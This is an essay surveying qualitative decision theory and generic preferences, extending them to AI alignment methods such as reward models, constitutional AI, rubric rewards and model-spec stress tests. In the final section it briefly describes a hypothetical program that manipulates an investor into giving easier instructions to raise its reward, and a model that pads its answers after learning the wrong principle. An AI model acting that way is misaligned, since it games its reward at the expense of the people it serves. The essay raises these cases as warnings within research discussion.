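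The statements are worth keeping even for someone who accepts this view. A list of them may fit on a page, but each function in the set has to assign a value to every outcome. The list also makes it easier to see what should change when the person changes her mind. Suppose the buyer takes back her preference for a station over parking. Her remaining statements are that parking is an improvement and that she prefers a garden to a station. They no longer imply that she wants a station or a garden, because both conclusions depended on her preferring a station to something she wanted. An adviser who has the list can notice this and ask her about both, whereas one who has only the numbers would go on looking for homes with gardens.

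## Generic preferences as reasons for a choice

Doyle and Thomason observed that people use generic preferences to recommend, explain, criticise and excuse decisions. Their example was "He bought the Jaguar because he likes sports cars." This explanation puts the Jaguar in a category and mentions a preference for that category, without comparing the Jaguar with any other car.

We can call "it's a sports car" a categorical reason for buying the Jaguar, because it cites a category the car belongs to. Doyle and Thomason did not use this phrase. Moral philosophers use it in a different sense, going back to Immanuel Kant, for a reason that applies to a person whatever she wants. "It's a sports car" is not categorical in that sense, because it is no reason for someone who doesn't care about sports cars.

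### From a preference to a verdict

Suppose the buyer is choosing between the Jaguar and an estate car. Four things matter a lot to him, and he considers them about equally important:

- the Jaguar is a sports car, which he likes;
- the Jaguar is expensive to run;
- the Jaguar has no room for his dog;
- he would have to wait nine months for the estate.

The estate also has four small advantages: it is quiet, and it has a big boot, heated seats and a good stereo.

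His reasoning might go like this:

1. He prefers sports cars to other cars.
2. The Jaguar is a sports car and the estate is not.
3. So he has some reason to choose the Jaguar.
4. He checks whether the cars are alike in everything else that matters to him.
5. They aren't, so he looks for other reasons on each side.
6. He weighs the reasons and decides.

Whether step 3 follows depends on what "prefers" means in step 1. If it means "prefers, other things being equal", step 1 applies only to cars that match in every other respect. The Jaguar and the estate don't, so nothing follows about which he should choose. He can conclude only that the Jaguar appeals to him at least as much as an otherwise identical car that isn't a sports car. That may explain part of its attraction, but he still needs steps 4 to 6 to reach a decision.

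If step 1 is a default, he can presume that the Jaguar is the better choice until he finds something that defeats the presumption. He could stop at step 3 and buy it. This is quicker but riskier, because he may not have thought of the dog yet.

As with the walker's umbrella, only the default reading allows exceptions. Suppose the man who bought the Jaguar would hate a sports car if he lived at the end of a farm track. Friends who knew this would probably still say that he bought it because he likes sports cars, so the default reading seems closer to how people explain choices.

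### Reasons that defeat other reasons

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), John Horty treats each reason as a default rule and ranks the rules by priority. Wassel and Thomason explain in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals* that this accounts for several familiar facts about reasons. A reason can settle a question if nothing opposes it, but other reasons can override it. Reasons can conflict, and sometimes one is clearly stronger.

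The buyer's rules might include "if a car is a sports car, buy it" and "if a car has no room for the dog, don't buy it". If the rule about the dog has the highest priority, he should buy the estate. If his four main reasons have equal priority, the theory gives two extensions, or sets of conclusions. He buys the Jaguar in one and the estate in the other, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between them. The estate's small advantages don't break the tie, because the rules about them rank below the rule in favour of sports cars. Another strong reason against the Jaguar wouldn't break it either, because the theory ranks rules individually and doesn't add them up.

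Wassel and Thomason used Horty's theory to describe how desires give rise to goals. One of their examples is a robot that has to keep its battery charged. A rule to recharge below 50 per cent gives the robot no reason to recharge at 90 per cent, even if it is idle and next to a charging station. They replaced this rule with a default that makes charging desirable whenever the battery isn't full, and gave the default a higher priority as the battery runs down. The robot will then top up its battery when it is idle and wait when it is busy.

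They also described a traveller who has forgotten his toothpaste. He derives a desire for toothpaste from his standing desire to brush his teeth at bedtime. He doesn't know where to buy any, so he cannot complete a plan, but he wants to find a drugstore. When he happens to pass one, he recognises the opportunity. The derived desire stays linked to the original and lapses if the original does. This avoids the problem of the planner that keeps pursuing a left glove after giving up on the pair. Similarly, the car buyer's wish for space would lapse if his dog went to live with his sister.

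The theory has trouble with compromises. Wassel and Thomason imagined a dieter who wants cheesecake as much as she wants to keep to her diet. She might sensibly order a low-calorie dessert, but neither desire alone leads to that choice, so it doesn't appear in either extension. A buyer torn between a sports car and a cheap one might likewise settle for a lively hatchback. Wassel and Thomason left this as an open problem and suggested that solving it might require fundamental changes to the logic.

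### Preferences that depend on what motivates the agent

In the standard theory, an agent's ranking of complete outcomes is fixed, and new information can alter its choices only by changing its beliefs about what its acts will lead to. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, proposed that the ranking itself depends on which reasons motivate the agent at the time. They define a motivating reason as a proposition that may affect how the agent ranks the options it is true of, and distinguish it from a normative reason, which bears on how the agent *ought* to rank them.

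Suppose the buyer's reasons have numerical weights: 5 for being a sports car, −4 for each of the three serious drawbacks, and 1 for each of the estate's small advantages. At the showroom he thinks of everything except the dog. The Jaguar scores 5 − 4 = 1 and the estate scores 4 − 4 = 0, so he prefers the Jaguar. On the way home, his partner asks where the dog will sit. He learns nothing new, since he already knew that he had a dog and that the Jaguar had two seats, but the lack of room now motivates him. The Jaguar's score falls to −3, and he prefers the estate.

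His preference has changed, but the weights have not. Dietrich and List showed when we can describe an agent in this way, with or without numbers. They stated two axioms:

- If the same motivating reasons are true of two options, the agent is indifferent between them.
- If new reasons start to motivate the agent but none of them is true of either option, its preference between the two stays the same.

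For example, if the buyer begins to care whether a car can tow a caravan, and neither car can, his choice between them should not change. Dietrich and List also assumed that if two sets of reasons could each motivate the agent, so could the set of reasons common to both. Their first theorem is that the axioms hold exactly when a single "weighing relation" between combinations of reasons determines the agent's preferences in every state of mind. The agent prefers one option to another when the relation ranks the first option's motivating reasons above the second's.

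The main step of the proof compares two states of mind. Suppose that cars *x* and *y* have certain combinations of motivating reasons in one state, and cars *x*′ and *y*′ have the same two combinations, respectively, in the other. A reason that motivates the agent in only one state isn't true of either car compared in that state, so by the second axiom we can remove it without changing the agent's preference between them. Once all such reasons are removed, *x* and *x*′ have the same motivating reasons, as do *y* and *y*′, so by the first axiom the agent is indifferent within each pair. The agent must therefore rank *x* and *y* the same way as *x*′ and *y*′, so a single ranking of combinations of reasons determines the agent's preferences in every state of mind.

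The second axiom is open to an obvious objection. Someone prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant, and neither serves wine. Then he starts to care whether Bordeaux is served with dinner, which gives him more refined tastes, and he switches to the vegan restaurant. Dietrich and List replied that another reason that is true of one of the restaurants, such as "the food is sophisticated", must also have begun to motivate him. This is plausible, but it makes the axiom hard to test, because we can explain away almost any counterexample by adding an unstated reason.

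The weighing relation can also go round in a circle. Dietrich and List gave an example with three cars:

| | Fast | Big | Environmentally friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummer | yes | yes | no |
| Beetle | yes | no | yes |
| Hybrid | no | yes | yes |

When only speed and size motivate the agent, she ranks the Beetle above the Hybrid, so speed outweighs size. When only size and the environment motivate her, she ranks the Hummer above the Beetle, so size outweighs the environment. When only speed and the environment motivate her, she ranks the Hybrid above the Hummer, so the environment outweighs speed. Her ranking of the cars is transitive in each state of mind, even though the underlying relation that weighs these considerations against each other is intransitive.

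The circle is possible because no car has exactly one of the three features. If there were also a car that was only fast, one that was only big and one that was only environmentally friendly, an agent motivated by all three features would have to rank those cars in order. Dietrich and List's second theorem generalises this point. If, for every possible combination of reasons, exactly those reasons are true of some option, the axioms guarantee a complete and transitive weighing relation.

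The circle can affect actual choices if the options on offer determine what motivates her. Suppose that when she chooses between two cars, she thinks only about how they differ. She then chooses the Beetle over the Hybrid, the Hybrid over the Hummer, and the Hummer over the Beetle, and no single ranking of the cars explains these choices.

When we gave the buyer weights, we assumed more than the theorems require, namely that each reason adds the same amount whatever else is true. According to Dietrich and List, only then can we say without qualification that a reason counts for or against an option. The ceteris paribus reading suggests a weaker condition. If being a sports car always makes a car more attractive to the buyer, it counts in the car's favour, even if it adds 5 when he is single and only 1 when he has children.

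*Preference based on reasons* (Osherson and Weinstein, 2011) built on this theory with a logic that labels each preference with the reasons it is based on. Someone may prefer to install a fire alarm for the sake of safety and prefer not to for the sake of money. Both statements are true, and her overall preference depends on how she combines safety and money. "He likes sports cars" could likewise be about driving pleasure alone. It would then still be true of a buyer who chose the estate, and he could cite it as a reason he had considered and rejected.

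### Comparing pros and cons without weights

Few buyers could say that a sports car is worth 5 and a heated seat 1. Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2008) studied rules that need only a rough level of importance for each reason, in *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*. Each reason is a pro or a con, and a reason at one level matters far more than any reason at the level below. The table applies five of their rules to the buyer's choice.

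| Rule | How it compares two options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | compares the strongest pros, and separately the strongest cons | Jaguar |
| Bipolar possibility | treats a con of one option as a pro of the other, then compares the strongest reason on each side | tie |
| Discri | removes reasons the options share, then applies the bipolar possibility rule | tie |
| BiLexi | finds the highest level where the numbers of pros or cons differ, and requires one option to do at least as well on both | no answer |
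| Lexi | subtracts cons from pros at each level, from the top down, until the results differ | estate |

The Jaguar has one strong pro and two strong cons, while the estate has no strong pros and one strong con. Under the Lexi rule, both score −1 at the top level, so the buyer compares them at the next level down, where the estate scores 4 and the Jaguar 0.

Dubois and colleagues used other examples to show where the simpler rules fail. Lucy can stay at home or spend part of the summer at her brother's magnificent house on the Riviera, where her only complaint is a mildly annoying sister-in-law. The Pareto rule can't compare these options, because the Riviera has both the stronger pro and the stronger con. The bipolar possibility rule sensibly favors the Riviera, but it can't separate the two very expensive gyms that Luka is considering. Price is the strongest reason against each, so they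 tie, even though one is badly located and its only advantage is a squash court he may never use. The last three rules cancel out the price and favor the other gym.

Lexi has the strongest theoretical support of the five rules. Dubois and colleagues proved that it is the only complete and transitive rule that agrees with every strict preference of the bipolar possibility rule, ignores reasons the options share, and keeps the original ranking of individual reasons. They also showed that adding up suitable numerical weights gives the same results. In the buyer's case, we could give each strong reason 8 points and each weak one 1. The Jaguar then scores 8 − 16 = −8 and the estate 4 − 8 = −4. So Lexi adds up weighted reasons, but the weights are so far apart that the buyer needs to know only the level of each reason.

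Bonnefon, Dubois and colleagues (2008), in *Qualitative Heuristics for Balancing the Pros and Cons*, tested eight rules, including these five, on 62 adults who made 33 choices about trading stamps from an invented country. Receiving a rare stamp was a strong pro and giving one away was a strong con, while common stamps were weak pros and cons. Participants could choose either trade, say they were indifferent, or say they couldn't decide and wouldn't leave the choice to chance.

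Importance mattered much more than quantity. For example, 90 per cent chose one rare stamp over four common ones. Lexi, which Bonnefon and colleagues called levelwise tallying, predicted the answers best. Dubois and colleagues reported that it matched nearly 80 per cent of about 2,000 decisions.

One of the stamp choices has the same structure as the choice between the cars. Participants could receive one rare stamp and give away two, or receive four common stamps and give away one rare one. Only 7 per cent chose the first trade, which corresponds to the Jaguar, and 45 per cent chose the second. Another 45 per cent couldn't decide, as BiLexi predicts. Lexi also predicted poorly when participants could either give away a common stamp or swap one rare stamp for another. It ranks the swap higher because the two rare stamps cancel out, but 45 per cent gave away the common stamp and only 38 per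 cent chose the swap.

The experiment is good evidence about how people combine reasons that someone has already sorted for them, but the buyer has to sort his own and may be unsure whether heated seats are a weak or a moderate reason. Stamps also suit these rules because receiving a rare stamp was always a pro.

### Reasons that change sides

In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature can count in favour of one option and against another, a view he calls holism about reasons. Normally, the fact that something looks red to you is a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same fact is a reason to believe it is blue. Similarly, a car's speed may count in favour of buying it if the buyer will drive it himself, but against buying it for his teenage daughter.

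If the same feature often counts for a choice in one case and against it in another, explanations that cite general preferences look suspect. "He likes fast cars" doesn't explain much about a buyer's choice if speed sometimes puts him off. An opponent of holism can reply that the full reason is that the car is fast and he will be the driver, which always counts in favour. Dancy would distinguish the reason from the conditions that allow it to be one. The buyer's reason is the car's speed, and the fact that his daughter won't be driving is a condition that allows speed to be a reason. There may also be no end to such conditions. For example, he wouldn't want a fast car if he had just lost his licence.

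The objection is serious for the ceteris paribus reading of generic preferences, which allows no reversals. It is also a problem for the rules for pros and cons, which assume that each reason is always on the same side. Dubois and colleagues allow a feature with a good and a bad side, such as eating chocolate, to count as two reasons. But speed in this example is good for one driver and bad for another, rather than good and bad at once.

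Horty's theory is compatible with holism. In Dancy's colour example, knowing about the drug excludes the usual rule, and a more specific rule supports the opposite conclusion. This shows that the same fact can support opposite conclusions in different situations, even if general rules govern reasons. Dietrich and List's weighing relation is also compatible with holism because it ranks whole combinations of reasons, but we can then no longer work out the ranking from a short list of weights.

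### Reasons given after the fact

Another objection is that people often invent their reasons. The buyer may have chosen the Jaguar because his neighbour has one, and mentioned sports cars only because that sounded better. As Osherson and Weinstein note, the reasons that come to mind aren't necessarily the ones that govern a choice.

The psychologists Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky (1993) argued in *Reason-based Choice* that looking for reasons can itself shape a decision. In one experiment, participants imagined serving on a jury in a custody case. Parent A was average in most respects and had a reasonable rapport with the child. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. Some participants chose which parent should get custody, and others chose which parent should be denied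 it.

| | Parent A | Parent B |
|---|---|---|
| Award custody | 36% | 64% |
| Deny custody | 45% | 55% |

If both groups had simply ranked the parents, Parent B's two figures would add up to about 100 per cent, but they add up to 119. Shafir and colleagues argued that people who have to award custody look for reasons to award it, people who have to deny it look for reasons to deny it, and Parent B has more of both.

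This result may not be reliable. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the custody question with several thousand people in *Many Labs 2*, a replication project, and found a small effect in the opposite direction.

Shafir and colleagues also described a study in which students imagined that they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. 54 per cent bought it when they imagined that they had passed, and 57 per cent when they imagined that they had failed. But when they didn't yet know the result, only 32 per cent bought it, and 61 per cent paid a $5 fee to keep the offer open until they knew. A student who would buy the holiday either way has no need to pay to wait for the result. Shafir and colleagues suggested that a student who has passed can buy the holiday to celebrate and one who has failed can buy it to console herself, but a student who doesn't know the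 result has neither reason.

Dietrich and List's theory can represent both patterns, because the question or the situation may change which reasons motivate someone. This flexibility means that the theory predicts little without a separate account of what motivates people, but the theory does help explain what an invented reason is. Dietrich and List call a preference justifiable if some acceptable set of reasons, weighed in an acceptable way, would have produced it. Someone who rationalises cites such a set although other reasons motivated him.

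Categories are especially useful for justifying a choice because people can often choose how to describe an option. In *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, Thomason (2016) discusses a case from the American National Society of Professional Engineers. A senior highway official wanted to join a firm that did business with his department, but state law required him to wait a year. He joined as an "independent contractor" instead of an employee. This let him argue that he had not broken the law, but the society's ethics board still judged his conduct unethical.

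We can test a stated reason against other choices, though it doesn't prove what caused the original one. If the buyer chose the Jaguar because it's a sports car, he should lose interest in a Jaguar that isn't one and show some interest in sports cars his neighbour doesn't own. An adviser and a client can test the client's reasons in the same way.

### Aethelred reconsiders

Doyle and Thomason open their survey with a story about a man named Aethelred who goes to see a financial planner. He is restless at work, worried about his health and more nervous about financial risk than he used to be. These concerns lead him to state a goal: "I want to retire at age 60."

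The planner describes what retiring at 60 might be like, and Aethelred dislikes every version. When she asks why he chose 60, he has no convincing answer, because he picked the number arbitrarily. He has much better reasons for keeping his salary and benefits. She also points out that many people who retire early are restless and dissatisfied. By the end of the meeting, he has put off the question for at least five years and plans to enjoy his work more in the meantime. Doyle and Thomason stressed that the planner neither brainwashed nor forced him.

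The standard theory easily accounts for part of this change, since Aethelred learned that early retirement often fails to cure restlessness and now expects less from it. It is harder to account for the role of his salary and benefits, which he already knew about but wasn't thinking about when he stated his goal. In Dietrich and List's terms, they became motivating reasons during the conversation. The planner couldn't have found this out by treating "retire at 60" as a fixed target and calculating how much he needed to save.

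Later researchers developed formal models of such changes. The logicians Johan van Benthem and Fenrong Liu (2007), in *Dynamic Logic of Preference Upgrade*, described operations that turn one preference order into another. Suppose Aethelred ranks four possibilities like this, from best to worst:

1. retire early, comfortable income
2. retire late, comfortable income
3. retire early, tight income
4. retire late, tight income

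One of their operations represents a suggestion. If the planner suggests retiring late and he accepts, we delete every comparison that puts an early retirement at least as high as a late one. He no longer ranks 1 above 2 or 4, or 3 above 4. But he still ranks 2 above 3, and a comfortable income above a tight one for either retirement date. The resulting ranking is transitive but incomplete, since he has no view about when to retire if his income would be comfortable either way, which fits his decision to put the matter off.

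A stronger operation ranks every late retirement above every early one and otherwise keeps Aethelred's old order. He would then rather retire late on a tight income than early on a comfortable one, but nothing in the conversation supports this. The resulting preference passes the every-member test and is as rigid as that test requires.

These operations describe how the ranking changes but not why. According to Osherson and Weinstein, Liu's later work derives preferences from priorities ordered by importance and studies how those preferences change with new information. If security becomes more important to Aethelred than free time, we can recompute his ranking from his priorities instead of editing it directly.

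Till Grüne-Yanoff and Sven Ove Hansson (2009) asked in *From Belief Revision to Preference Change* how far theories of belief revision can serve as a model for changes in preference. Those theories usually assume that an agent who accepts something new should give up as little as possible of what it accepted before. With preferences, this advice can be ambiguous. Suppose the car buyer ranks the Jaguar first, the estate second and a hatchback third, and then comes to prefer the hatchback to the Jaguar. There are two simple ways to revise his ranking:

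- move the hatchback to the top, which leaves the Jaguar above the estate;
- move the Jaguar to the bottom, which leaves the estate above the hatchback.

Each moves a single car, but they recommend different purchases. If he changed his mind because he test-drove the hatchback and loved it, the first is more plausible. If he changed it because he remembered the dog, and the hatchback has room for a dog, he should move the Jaguar to the bottom and buy the estate.

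## AI systems given goals in words and concepts

Aethelred's planner found out what he wanted, questioned it and helped him change it. Doyle and Thomason hoped that computers would do this work. Thomason had named the task sympathetic planning in 1998, because the program has to plan with another person's preferences. In his account, the program keeps its own beliefs about the world, such as how markets behave, and adjusts only its utilities to suit the client. The client benefits because the program can search through far more plans than she could and may have more information about the subject. But its advice is useful only if its model of her preferences is accurate. In 1999, Doyle and Thomason knew of almost nobody building advisory systems based on decision theory.

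An assistant can apply a person's general preferences to circumstances she may not have considered. Suppose a newcomer to a town tells an assistant that she prefers shops that save driving to shops that save money. Under the ceteris paribus rule, she prefers a nearby expensive shop to a distant cheap one if the two are otherwise alike. The assistant can therefore infer which of two shops she would prefer, even if she has never seen either. If the nearby shop turns out to sell poor vegetables, the shops are no longer otherwise alike, and the assistant has to ask her how much that matters.

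The system also has to work out what she counts as saving driving. Switching to a shop two minutes closer would save a little driving but add £30 to the weekly bill, and she probably wasn't thinking of cases like that.

### "Invest in companies that respect the environment"

Suppose the investor from the 1999 survey turns her preference into an instruction to a program: "Invest in companies that respect the environment." The program first has to decide which companies these are. If it scored companies by their emissions per pound of sales, a furniture maker could improve its score by closing its factory and buying the same furniture from a supplier, without reducing pollution. A bank that lends to coal mines would also score well, because its offices emit very little.

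In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that such concepts can't be reduced to observable features. They use the word "thick" for concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as health and beauty. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, we have to estimate what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. Respect for the environment seems to be a thick concept too. They suggest that many such concepts may be approximated by language models, which learn from how people use the words. This would help with the bank, but less with a wind farm built on a drained marsh. People who understand the words still disagree about such cases, so the program needs to know what this investor thinks.

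The system also has to decide what to hold equal. It may buy shares in the cleanest oil producer if it compares companies only within the same industry, but sell every oil share if it compares them across industries. The investor's sentence fits both policies, and the choice between them depends on the framing, as the job seeker's preference about hours did.

Her instruction may also conflict with her other goals. Suppose she has £100,000 to invest for twenty years. An ordinary fund with an expected return of 6 per cent a year would grow to about £321,000, and an environmental fund with an expected return of 5 per cent would grow to about £265,000. A program that treats the instruction as a target condition will give up the difference without asking. A program that reads it strictly as "other things being equal" may never act on it, because two funds rarely have exactly the same expected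 return. Neither is likely to be what she meant. It would be better for the program to ask how much return she is willing to give up, and to explain that even half a percentage point would cost her about £29,000.

Finally, she may want to know why the program chose a particular fund. "Its companies respect the environment" is a categorical reason, and it may be true of the fund even if the program chose it only for its low fees. We can test a person's stated reason only against his other choices, but we can run a program again with one input changed. If it still picks the fund when we change only the fund's environmental record from good to bad, the good record wasn't necessary for the choice. The record may still have counted in the fund's favour, so a thorough test would also vary the fees and returns.

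### An agent that fills in its own goals

Some agent programs handled part of this before language models came into wide use. In *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents*, Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers (2022) worked with programs that represent an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. Such agents could choose how to achieve a goal, and Mohajeriparizi and colleagues wanted them also to choose what to achieve when the goal is abstract, such as "eat something" or "meet someone".

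In one example, an agent has to go to a restaurant and order a three-course meal, but nobody has specified the restaurant or the meal. Its options are a French restaurant and an Italian one, and two soups, two main courses and two wines, which make eight possible meals. By default, programs of this type take the first option that fits their rules. The agent is already in the French restaurant, but it leaves for the Italian one and orders vegetable soup, fish and white wine.

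Mohajeriparizi and colleagues translated the preferences in a CP-net into logical rules and stored them with the agent's beliefs, so that the agent could consult them whenever it had to fill in a detail. They also used an extension of CP-nets that allows statements such as "I prefer French to Italian, regardless of the wine". A French meal then ranks above an Italian meal even if only the Italian meal comes with the right wine. The user can therefore state a priority explicitly instead of leaving it to the structure of the graph.

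The agent can choose any option that the stated preferences don't show to be worse than another, without having to prove that it is better than every alternative. This is sensible for a task like ordering dinner, but the agent will sometimes decide a question that the user has said nothing about.

This system is directly linked to qualitative decision theory because it uses CP-nets and their ceteris paribus interpretation. But the designer has to list what counts as a restaurant, a soup or a wine. For the agent to follow the investor's instruction, someone would have to list the companies that respect the environment, which is the hardest part of the task.

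### Comparing responses and writing principles

A language model can apply a phrase to cases that nobody has labelled, so it doesn't need such a list. Its developers still have to train it to respond well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score each response, and the developers train the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

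Reward models usually rest on the assumption that people choose the better response more often, but not always. If responses *a* and *b* have rewards *r*ₐ and *r*_b, the probability that someone chooses *a* is

P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*r*ₐ − *r*_b))),

where β measures how consistently people choose the response with the higher reward. If β is 1 and *a*'s reward is higher by 1, people choose *a* about 73 per cent of the time. The trained model gives every response a number, so it ranks any two responses, including pairs that people would find impossible to compare.

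Each comparison is between two single responses, so someone who prefers a long, polite and accurate answer to a short, rude and inaccurate one hasn't indicated which differences mattered. Developers can instead write down principles, such as "choose the more polite response". In constitutional AI, a language model uses a list of such principles, called the constitution, to criticise and revise responses, and developers train a model on the results.

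A principle of this kind resembles a generic preference because it covers a whole class of responses and doesn't specify what to hold equal. But Constitutional AI did not develop from Doyle and Thomason's work, and the ceteris paribus definition requires checking every matching pair of responses, which a language model doesn't do when it applies a principle.

### Recovering principles from comparisons

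Developers often have many comparisons and no record of the reasons behind them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried to recover principles from such data. They looked for a short list of principles that would enable a language model to reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model looks at each pair of responses and the person's choice, and proposes principles that could explain it.
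2. The program groups similar principles together.
3. It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each of these principles to the pairs, and records whether it favours the first response, favours the second or isn't relevant.
5. The program discards principles that apply to few pairs or don't help to reproduce the choices, and keeps the best of the rest.

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. Language models already agree with most of these judgements, so a list of principles could add little. The researchers therefore also reversed all the judgements to see whether the method could recover preferences that the model didn't share. They extracted principles from 65 reversed comparisons and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed judgements without the principles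 and 66 per cent with them. An older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did no better than chance with the same principles, so the usefulness of written principles depends on how well the model can follow them.

The method can also reveal unintended preferences. In one large set of comparisons, the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted 57 per cent of the choices to which it applied. Findeis and colleagues took this as a sign of a bias towards long answers.

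But the figure doesn't show that people prefer longer answers, other things being equal. Suppose they care only about how informative an answer is, and pick the more informative one 80 per cent of the time. If the longer answer is also more informative in 62 per cent of pairs, people will pick it 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 57 per cent of the time. The same thing happened with the job seeker when long hours usually went with high pay. To separate the two explanations, we would have to compare long and short answers that contain the same information.

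Findeis and colleagues warned that their principles may not be people's actual reasons for their choices, and that several different lists may fit the data equally well. A model trained on the wrong list could reproduce the original choices but make the wrong choice in new cases. For example, if it learned to prefer longer answers when people wanted more informative ones, it would pad its answers.

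### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, often written for a single prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a small language model on questions in medicine and science. Each rubric had between 7 and 20 criteria. In one version of the method, a second language model judged whether the response met each criterion, and the reward was

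*r* = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria).

"Essential" criteria had a weight of 1, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. Avoiding a common mistake had a weight of 0.9.

These weights let minor merits outweigh a serious omission. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria, one important one and two optional ones, with a total weight of 3.3. A response that meets only the two essential criteria gets 2/3.3, or 0.61. A response that misses one essential criterion but meets everything else gets 2.3/3.3, or 0.70. If the missing point is to tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, the worse response gets the higher score. The Lexi rule for pros and cons would avoid this, but it would ignore the minor criteria unless the responses tied on the major ones.

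Gunjal and colleagues got better results when they gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score than when they used fixed weights, which they described as easier to interpret but brittle. In their main experiment, this method improved on a judge without a rubric by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by up to 7 per cent on a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, which may favour a model trained with them, so the smaller gain on the science test is more independent evidence.

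A further experiment compared several ways of producing the reward. The scores are for 1,000 HealthBench prompts that the researchers kept out of training.

| How the judge scored responses during training | Test score |
|---|---|
| Overall impression | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
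| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics added about 8 points when no reference answer was available and about 4 points when one was. A reference answer made about as much difference as a rubric, so part of the benefit comes from knowing what a good answer contains. The experiment didn't compare rubrics with a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons, so it doesn't establish whether statements about classes are better training material than comparisons of single responses.

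Gunjal and colleagues also tried applying the same list of criteria, such as "the response is concise", to every prompt. This worked less well than writing a rubric for each prompt. The general criteria missed what mattered for the particular question. In terms of generic preferences, which Gunjal and colleagues don't use, most of the useful preferences were conditional.

Rubrics can also supplement rewards for answers that a program can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning even when the final answer is correct. With a reward for the final answer alone, a solution either meets the goal or misses it.

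### When written principles conflict

Developers also write general specifications of how their models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for situations where the principles in these documents conflict. They started with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests in which the two values in a pair conflict. In one request, a manager wants a paragraph for the board claiming that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve costs, with no caveats.

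The researchers put these requests to twelve leading models of the time and scored each response from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. Responses to more than 70,000 of the requests differed widely. The researchers then had three language models from different companies judge, by majority vote, whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. A response failed if the judges found it non-compliant or unclear.

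All five responses failed for 1.1 per cent of a random sample of requests and for 5.1 per cent of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues argued that when five very different responses all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. This is a good reason to inspect those cases, but it doesn't prove a contradiction in the rules, since a sixth response might have complied.

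Their clearest conflict involves requests for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. Helping may break a principle about safety, and refusing may break the principle "assume best intentions". Ranking safety first would not be enough to resolve the conflict, because even a complete ranking doesn't determine which cases fall under a concept such as safety. The specification did not list these risks as off limits, so the model would still have to decide whether the request was dangerous enough for the safety principle to apply.

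The same difficulty arose in judging the responses. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 passed the response because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. Both applied a requirement of factual accuracy but disagreed about whether an omission could violate it. Each pair of the three judges agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of responses.

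The specification also left some choices open. When a user in danger wanted to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested other ways of staying safe while others just refused, and the judges passed all of these responses. A list of goals leaves similar gaps in a home buyer's ranking, though Zhang and colleagues don't make this comparison. A model still has to respond where there is a gap, and its developer's training affects how it does. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility in such cases, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency.

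The researchers designed the requests to cause conflicts, so these rates don't indicate how often ordinary users run into them. They also tested only the 2025 version of one company's specification. Even so, given the examples, a longer list of principles seems unlikely to remove the need for judgement.

### Should AI systems aim to satisfy preferences at all?

Tan and colleagues reject the idea that an AI system is aligned when it satisfies people's preferences as fully as possible. They argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from values and reasons. A record that someone chose one fund over another omits her reason, and without it we can't tell what she would choose in a new situation. Using a utility function also requires assuming that her values can always be traded off against each other. Expected utility theory explains how to act on preferences, but not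 which preferences are acceptable.

They propose modelling human decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options against each of her values, combines these evaluations as far as she can, and then decides. The investor might judge two funds on their returns and their environmental records and find that she can't combine the two judgements. The model then leaves the funds unranked, whereas a utility function would have to rank one above the other or score them equally.

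Tan and colleagues themselves draw two links to qualitative decision theory. They recommend CP-nets as one way to represent incomplete preferences, and they point to logics of preference between propositions, including von Wright's, as tools for reasoning about what we ought to prefer.

Tan and colleagues also warn against a program that collects a separate reward for each instruction and adds up the rewards over time. Suppose an investment program's expected reward is 10 for following "buy a cheap index fund" and 6 for following "invest in companies that respect the environment". It can increase its total by persuading the investor to give the first instruction, which is easier. They suggest that a program could instead have complete preferences about how to carry out each instruction, but none about which instructions it receives. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this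 at scale.

They would have AI systems follow standards suited to their roles instead of preferences. The people affected would negotiate these standards. On this view, a good investment assistant would tell the client about the £56,000 and leave the decision to her. *Position* (2026), a paper on the aims of alignment, also rejects preference matching but objects to negotiated standards. If the people negotiating have harmful values, the negotiated standards may reflect those values, so the paper calls for a minimum standard that isn't open to negotiation.

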